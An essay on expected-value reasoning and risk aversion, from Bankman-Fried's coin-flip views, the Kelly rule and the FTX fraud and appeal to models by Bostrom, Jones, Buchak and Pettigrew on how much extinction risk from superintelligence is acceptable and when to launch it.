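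Bankman-Fried extended his argument from welfare to money in an April 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours. He argued that doing good has no diminishing returns, since "more good is more good", and that donors could probably spend at least $100 billion before they risked running out of good uses for it. He completely agreed when the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion would be madness for someone who wanted the money for himself, but "not so crazy" for an altruist.

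He described the founding of FTX in the same terms. He had given it a 20% chance of success, the most optimistic estimate in the company, and went ahead because success would be worth so much. But this decision did not require an unusual attitude to risk. As Sarah Constantin points out in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, an ordinary, self-interested founder would happily accept a 20% chance of a business earning $400 million a year.

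The text accompanying the interview used a harder case, a choice between donating $1 billion for certain and a 10% chance of donating $15 billion. It recommended the gamble, which has an expected value of $1.5 billion, and called this approach "totally rational". The journalist Matthew Yglesias criticized the passage, and after FTX collapsed, Wiblin (2022) retracted it in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*.

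The gamble is better only if $15 billion does more than ten times as much good as $1 billion. A sensible foundation funds its best projects first, so later grants do less good per dollar. Wiblin thought $15 billion would multiply total funding by between two and five in the small fields that Bankman-Fried cared about most, and that the last grant would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first. He therefore leaned towards the certain $1 billion. He would have gambled if the choice were between a certain $1 million and a 10% chance of $15 million, because $15 million spread over several years would add less than 1% to those fields' funding.

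Wiblin mentions a logarithmic model of returns, in which every doubling of a field's funding does the same amount of good, but he does not work out the results. Under this model, the better option depends on how much other donors give. If they give $3.75 billion, so that another $15 billion would multiply the total by five, the certain $1 billion does nearly 50% more good than the gamble. If they give $15 billion, the gamble does about 7% more good. The two options do equal good when other donors give about $11.5 billion. The original advice was wrong as a general rule, though it could have been right for a well-funded cause.

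One reader defended the gamble on these grounds, arguing that there were still very large things to buy, such as a stake in the chipmaker TSMC. Wiblin agreed that there was a plausible case for either choice. But he called risk neutrality about dollars "severely misguided" as a general approach, and gave two more reasons against it. Organizations that rely on a foundation can be left with half-finished work if its money disappears, so a lost gamble may do more harm than never having had the money. Donors' fortunes also tend to fall together, for example in a recession, so others may be unable to make up the loss.

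### The Kelly rule

Cowen's game is all or nothing, but an investor can usually choose how much to stake. Suppose she has a 51% chance of winning an even-money bet, and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. If she stakes a fraction f of her money, her expected utility changes by

0.51 × log(1 + f) + 0.49 × log(1 − f)

This is greatest when 0.51/(1 + f) = 0.49/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. She should stake 2% of her money, whereas a risk-neutral investor would stake all of it. Under this method, called the Kelly rule, she would stake half her money if her chance of winning were 75%.

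Constantin shows that the rule does not depend on logarithmic utility. Each bet multiplies the investor's wealth by some factor, so the logarithm of her final wealth is a sum of many independent terms. Over a long series of bets, the average of those terms settles close to its expected value. Betting the fraction that maximizes the expected logarithm will therefore almost certainly leave her richer in the end than betting any other fixed fraction. The table shows the results of 1,000 bets at 51% for someone who starts with $1.

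| Share staked on each bet | Median final wealth | Expected final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.22 | $1.49 |
| 4% | $1.00 | $2.22 |
| 10% | $0.05 | $7.37 |
| 100% | $0 | about $400 million |

Bankman-Fried rejected the Kelly rule in a 2020 Twitter thread. He imagined a single bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. Under the rule, someone with $100,000 would stake about $10,000, but he said he would stake more like $50,000, because his utility was "closer to linear" in money. He wanted to help solve problems that would cost trillions of dollars, and his own gains and losses were small compared with those sums.

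Constantin replies that this was an error and not just an unusual preference, since betting more than the rule allows means accepting almost certain ruin in the long run. That claim is too strong, because someone who stakes 4% in the table breaks even in the median case and has higher expected wealth than at 2%. If her utility is linear in money, she has no mathematical reason to care about the median instead of the average. Constantin also says that the average is high only because of outcomes with zero probability, but the chance of winning 1,000 bets in a row is extremely small, not zero.

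Her better objection is that a large donor's utility is not linear in money, because no charity can absorb billions of dollars by doing more of exactly the same thing. Bankman-Fried's own foundation supported many small, new organizations, as a donor does when returns diminish.

The Kelly rule cannot guide a player in Cowen's game, however, because the player must stake the whole Earth rather than 2% of it. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a person with logarithmic utility over the world's total welfare would refuse any chance of losing everything, no matter how small the chance or how large the prize. Diminishing returns to money give a donor good reasons for caution, but they do not show how to treat risks to welfare itself.

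### The criticism and the trial

In September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, published an essay warning that maximization is perilous. He argued that people who maximize one thing will sacrifice everything else for it, and that they may be wrong about what matters. He thought effective altruists mostly avoided the danger by being more moderate than their ideas. A maximizer may sacrifice honesty, so the warning applies to more than attitudes to risk.

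Caroline Ellison, who had run Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, testified at his 2023 trial that he talked about being willing to flip a coin that would destroy the world on tails, as long as heads made the world more than twice as good. She also said he did not accept rules against lying and stealing, because he thought the only rule that mattered was to maximize utility.

Judge Lewis Kaplan brought up the coin flip again when he sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in March 2024. According to a report of the hearing that Cowen reproduces in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, Kaplan called Bankman-Fried a man "willing to flip a coin" over the continued existence of life on Earth. Kaplan added that the customers' money was not Bankman-Fried's to use. He put customers' losses at about $8 billion and those of investors and lenders at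 another $3 billion.

Legally, Bankman-Fried's guilt did not depend on whether his bets had good odds. On appeal, he argued that the jury should have heard evidence that his investments were sound and that people would get their money back. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reports that the judges disagreed, saying he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it. Some of the investments did turn out well, and FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic helped substantially to repay customers, according to the writer Molly White. But this does not change the fact that the customers had not agreed to the gamble.

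### Did expected value reasoning lead to the fraud?

Defenders of expected value reasoning say that it does not justify the fraud. In Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement who had advised Bankman-Fried's foundation, says the fraud had hugely negative expected value.

As a simplified example, suppose a firm secretly stakes $8 billion of deposits on an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning. The expected gain is $160 million. If a loss would also expose the fraud, further damage of more than about $330 million would make the expected value negative. When FTX collapsed, more than a million customers could not withdraw their money, Bankman-Fried lost the fortune from which he had hoped to give away billions, and the reputations of the causes he supported suffered.

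This reply is right about honest calculations, but a dishonest or overconfident person can easily get a different answer. Such a person could decide that a dollar given to charity does ten times as much good as a dollar left with a cryptocurrency trader, and assume that nobody will find out. MacAskill responds that utilitarians since John Stuart Mill have advised people to keep to firm moral rules because those who calculate exceptions tend to get them wrong. Bankman-Fried knew this argument. Before he founded FTX, he commented that it was obvious when someone shared an essay by Yudkowsky that made it. If Ellison's account is accurate, he later stopped believing it or had never applied it to himself.

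There is good evidence that Bankman-Fried took large risks as well as defending them in conversation. In early 2018 several of his colleagues at Alameda tried to force him out and then left. MacAskill recalls them saying that he was reckless and preferred doubling down to accepting a lower return. Constantin adds that FTX borrowed against a token it had issued itself, which would fail if the token's price fell. This fits his stated views, although he may have been drawn to those views because he already liked risk.

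The evidence that he committed fraud because of an expected value calculation is much weaker. MacAskill had worried that the trial might turn up a spreadsheet weighing the fraud's pros and cons, but no such plan emerged. He cites Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor who has studied white-collar criminals and found that they rarely weigh their crimes this way and that many drift into fraud without thinking of it as fraud. The appeals court also found that Bankman-Fried spent customers' money on real estate and political contributions, and the property is hard to explain as an attempt to do the most good.

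His own forecasts also suggest that he did not expect ruin. He told 80,000 Hours that he had less than a 10% chance of giving away under $1 billion, and about an even chance of giving away more than $50 billion. He may have been misleading his listeners, but if he meant what he said, he was badly overconfident rather than knowingly accepting a bet he would probably lose.

MacAskill does allow for an indirect influence, in that Bankman-Fried may have paid too little attention to what could go wrong, or felt that his good works entitled him to break rules, which psychologists call moral licensing. Neither MacAskill nor Ellison is a neutral witness. He helped found the movement whose responsibility is in question, and she had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors when she testified. Her testimony is still the strongest evidence of a close connection, because it concerns lying and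 stealing directly. The evidence makes it likely that risk neutrality encouraged Bankman-Fried to take bigger risks. It does not show that the doctrine led him to take the deposits, and he could have held the same view of Cowen's game without taking them.

### The argument in 2026

The appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. Kaplan had refused a new trial in April. Bankman-Fried has also asked for a pardon, but President Trump has said publicly that he will not grant one, according to Bitcoin Magazine. Bankman-Fried can still petition the Supreme Court or file a habeas petition challenging his imprisonment.

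Critics of effective altruism returned to the case later in the year, as Anthropic, whose founders had links to the movement, prepared to sell shares to the public. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, blames MacAskill for persuading Bankman-Fried to get rich in order to give, and warns that the share sale will bring the movement billions of dollars. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the day Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama series about Bankman-Fried and Ellison. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, treats both events as examples of people using promises to give money away to excuse recklessness in making it.

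In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) describe a campaign against effective altruism by Trump administration officials in September. They say that opponents of AI regulation use such attacks to discredit wider concern about AI.

The fraud is a fair reason to ask who oversees the movement's largest donors, and MacAskill now puts more weight on governance than on judging people's character. But the fraud is not evidence about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Wiblin's point about donors whose fortunes fall together is more relevant to Anthropic's new billionaires. The company's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If much of the money for AI safety comes to depend on one AI company's shares, a fall in their price would reduce many donors' giving at the same time.

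## Risk aversion and the decision to build superintelligence

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. Like the double-or-nothing game in Cowen's thought experiment, this could bring enormous benefits or kill everyone. Whether the expected value rule favours going ahead depends on whose lives count. The rule can favour launching superintelligence despite a very high risk of extinction if only existing people count, but it can favour waiting for centuries if everyone who might ever live counts.

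### Extra years for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the common comparison, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive is on course to die.

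Suppose that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

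Even a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 140. The risk at which a launch stops raising life expectancy depends on how many years superintelligence would add to survivors' lives. If it added only 20, that risk would be 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so it does not show that anyone should accept such a risk when waiting could reduce it. Bostrom does not estimate the actual risk, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He also says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects. He claims that the world without superintelligence isn't safe either, and that on this view even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth taking.

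### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom's model assumes that one person in 40 dies each year. This is well above today's actual rate of about one in 130, but a constant rate of one in 40 gives people the assumed average of 40 years left. Another year's delay is worthwhile, roughly, if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die during that year but would have survived a launch. If safety work reduces the risk at a constant rate, the best delay in years is

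t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the initial risk, r is the rate at which it declines, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

The table applies Bostrom's formulas to a case where safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk every year. Each column after the first delay column adds one assumption to the previous one.

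| Initial risk | Years of life only | Future years discounted at 3% a year | Life twice as good after launch | Risk aversion about years of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 0 | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a launch might add. The better life would be after launch, the more people lose by waiting. Risk aversion lengthens the delay a little more, but someone who starts with a 50% risk still launches when it has fallen to about 21%. At an initial risk of 5%, launching almost immediately is best in all four versions.

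Slower safety progress can shorten the optimal wait before launch. With an initial risk of 50%, the basic formula gives a wait of 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but an immediate launch if it falls by only 1% a year, because most people would die before the risk fell much.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work progresses at a constant rate. He expects it to go fastest just after the first sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can study the system and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that point for months or a few years, and in some the best plan also involves reaching that point sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can test the system, he recommends basing the length of the pause on the results.

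### Counting future people

In his 2003 paper on delayed technology, Bostrom took the impersonal view, which also counts people who will exist only if humanity survives. He showed that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. Suppose humanity could last another billion years and every year is equally valuable. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total value, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would roughly make up for it.

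The impersonal view favours launching eventually, because other disasters could destroy humanity while it waits. Suppose AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its level each year, other threats carry a 0.01% yearly chance of extinction, and a successful launch would end those threats. Humanity's chance of survival is then greatest if it waits about 390 years. With the same AI risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's person-affecting formula favours launching today. Both calculations are risk-neutral, and they differ because nobody now alive would benefit from a launch in 390 years.

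### Objections to Bostrom's argument

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's conclusion depends mostly on his choice of a person-affecting view. Bostrom helped found the school of thought that gives great weight to future generations, and Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing the person-affecting calculation first. Some readers made a similar complaint in an online discussion of the paper, and one compared the view to that of a person willing to kill anyone to live longer.

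Bostrom replied there that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He sees it as one component of a more complicated ethics and thinks it is useful to work out what each component implies. He also argued that governments come closer to benefiting their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. The critic is right. Even a modest concern for humanity's survival could change the result, since so many future lives may be at stake.

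Häggström also thinks the model leaves out what existing people want. He expects that most would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but other readers agreed that people want their children to live and the world to continue. Bostrom considers concern for relatives in his paper, but argues that it largely cancels out because young people also want their parents and grandparents to live. His argument does not address a wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died.

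Häggström's third objection concerns consent. He would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and he points out that Bostrom does not mention consent. The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a patient decides whether to have an operation, while a company that launched superintelligence would decide for eight billion people. An average gain in life expectancy does not give anyone the right to impose the risk on them. They would also disagree about the timing. Bostrom himself notes that the old, sick and poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

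Other readers asked why medicine could not extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would lengthen the best delay before launching it. In the paper, he tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls before launch to a level that gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The best delay then becomes only moderately longer with a 3% discount rate, but can become very long with a lower one.

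### Risk aversion about consumption

Economists often describe attitudes to risk with a utility function that has **constant relative risk aversion**. For consumption c and a coefficient γ, it is

u(c) = c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or log c if γ = 1

A higher coefficient means that the value of extra consumption falls faster as consumption grows. If γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same utility. If γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so total utility has an upper limit.

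Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, uses this function to ask how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster economic growth. In the simpler of two models in the working version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so the risk from running the AI for another year is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer they value their lives more highly, and they should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With logarithmic utility, this happens after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three.

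This result is sensitive to the assumed yearly risk. If that risk is 2%, the cost of the first year is 12% of consumption, which is more than the gain, so nobody should turn the AI on.

The result also depends on the coefficient. If death has a utility of 0 and γ = 2, Jones's figures imply that an average American life today has a utility of 6 and that infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven risk of death for that, and the limit is lower still because the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI. Jones's second model, in which society faces the whole risk at once, gives these limits:

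| Coefficient | 10% yearly growth | Infinite consumption immediately | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

A later summary in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) puts the acceptable risk at 33% for logarithmic utility and at 2% or less for a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or 3. These limits are slightly stricter than those in the working version.

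The last column shows why longer lives matter so much. A rich person gains little from another television, but someone who avoids dying of cancer gains years of life, which an AI catastrophe would take away. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and treating it as worse would lower all the limits.

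Bostrom's risk-averse calculations use the same kind of function with a coefficient of 0.26. This coefficient describes how quickly extra years of life lose their value, after adjusting for quality and discounting, and Bostrom takes it from studies of how people value length of life. Jones's coefficient of 2 or 3 describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value within a year, so Bostrom's lower number does not by itself mean that he assumes less risk aversion. Jones does not assume that an extra year is worth less to someone who already expects to live a long time, so in that respect he is less risk-averse than Bostrom.

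In the simple choice between 40 and 1,400 years of life, a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26 lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%. Lowering it to 30% would take a coefficient of about 0.9. The large gap between Bostrom's threshold and Jones's 2% therefore comes mostly from what they expect AI to provide. Bostrom assumes that people will live 35 times as long, while for his strictest figures Jones assumes only that they will be richer.

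Concern for existing people can also justify spending heavily on safety. If people value their lives at $10 million each, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, which is more than a year's output per person. Jones ran simulations under a wide range of assumptions, with an extinction risk between 0% and 2% and no value placed on future generations. Optimal spending averaged 8% of national income, although it was zero in a third of the simulations.

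### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a different account of risk aversion, **risk-weighted expected utility**. It allows someone to be cautious even when every extra unit of a good is worth as much as the last. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has a higher expected value, but it seems reasonable to choose the first.

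For a gamble with two outcomes, Buchak's rule starts with the value of the worse one and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function of its probability:

Score = worse value + R(p) × (better value − worse value)

If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse person can use R(p) = p², which gives less weight to the improvement. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a future worth +100 and a 30% chance of one worth −100. The expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = +40. The risk-weighted score is −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, so this person would prefer a certain outcome worth 0.

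Squaring probabilities in Bostrom's simple model lowers the highest acceptable risk of extinction from 97% to 83%. The reduction is larger if failure could be worse than death, a possibility that several of Bostrom's readers said he had neglected. Suppose, again for illustration, that a failed launch would lead to 1,400 years of misery, and that each of those years would be as bad as a year after a successful launch would be good. A risk-neutral person should then accept at most a 49% chance of failure, and someone who squares probabilities should accept at most 28%.

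### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Miserable futures are also central to Pettigrew's challenge to longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-term future should be a top priority. Preventing extinction makes both a long happy future and a long miserable one more likely. In his model, the happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad. The happy future has a one in 100,000 chance and the miserable one has a one in ten million chance, so a risk-neutral person should try to prevent extinction.

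Pettigrew then applies Buchak's rule with R(p) = p^1.5, a moderate degree of risk aversion at which the birdwatcher would prefer a certain 36 species to an even chance of 100. The happy future's weight falls from 10⁻⁵ to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, while the miserable future's weight rises from 10⁻⁷ to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The miserable future now counts nearly five times as much, although it is a hundred times less likely, so extinction becomes preferable to continuing the gamble.

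Pettigrew argues that even people who are not risk-averse may have to accept this conclusion. He gives the example of a lead hiker who must decide whether a roped group should risk a dangerous climb that some members would refuse. He thinks she should turn back, and he infers that anyone whose choices could harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. He adds that most people are cautious. He ends the draft unsure what to conclude. In the published version, he presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as a case for hastening extinction.

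Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that even someone who accepts the rule should prefer to make the miserable future less likely by raising the chance of a good future, for example by working against permanent totalitarianism, than by raising the chance of extinction. This holds whatever one's attitude to risk. Realistic ways of causing extinction, such as war or uncontrolled AI, would also create a risk of prolonged suffering. This is a strong practical reply, but it does not restore the case for preventing extinction without also improving the future.

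They instead explain the hiker's duty as a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also doubt that anyone can defer to the risk attitudes of future people, because today's choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be.

Another of their examples raises doubts about Buchak's rule itself. Suppose that civilizations on Earth and on another planet will either all turn out well or all turn out badly, with the probabilities and values in the illustration above. If humanity waits before going extinct, it has an even chance of becoming able to prevent the other civilization from arising. Someone who squares probabilities considers the other civilization a bad gamble and would want to prevent it. But under the rule, immediate extinction scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, so the rule favours immediate extinction, which gives up the chance of prevention.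 This happens because waiting adds a middling outcome, which reduces the weight of the best outcome more than that of the worst.

### Different kinds of risk aversion

A person who wants to avoid the worst outcomes for the world may give priority to preventing catastrophes. But donors who want to be confident that their own donation achieves something may prefer a health charity, because a donation to reduce extinction risk will almost certainly make no difference. This second attitude is hard to defend if the aim is to benefit others, because it makes the donor's own success part of the goal.

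Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compares causes under several formal models of risk aversion and finds that some strengthen the case for reducing existential risk, while others favour global health and other causes. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* similarly finds that one kind of risk aversion favours helping insects, which are very numerous but may not be able to suffer, while two others favour helping animals that are more likely to be sentient, such as chickens.

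Risk aversion can also be a reason to support several causes at once. If two charities each have an independent 50% chance of success, dividing a donation between them gives a 75% chance of doing some good. In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, Buchak argues that either risk aversion or a dislike of unknown probabilities can justify dividing donations. Rethink Priorities still calculates expected value, but it now plans to also use other rules, including Buchak's, and to look for options that do well under all of them. When it considers only the next few generations, one such option is campaigning for companies to treat chickens better.
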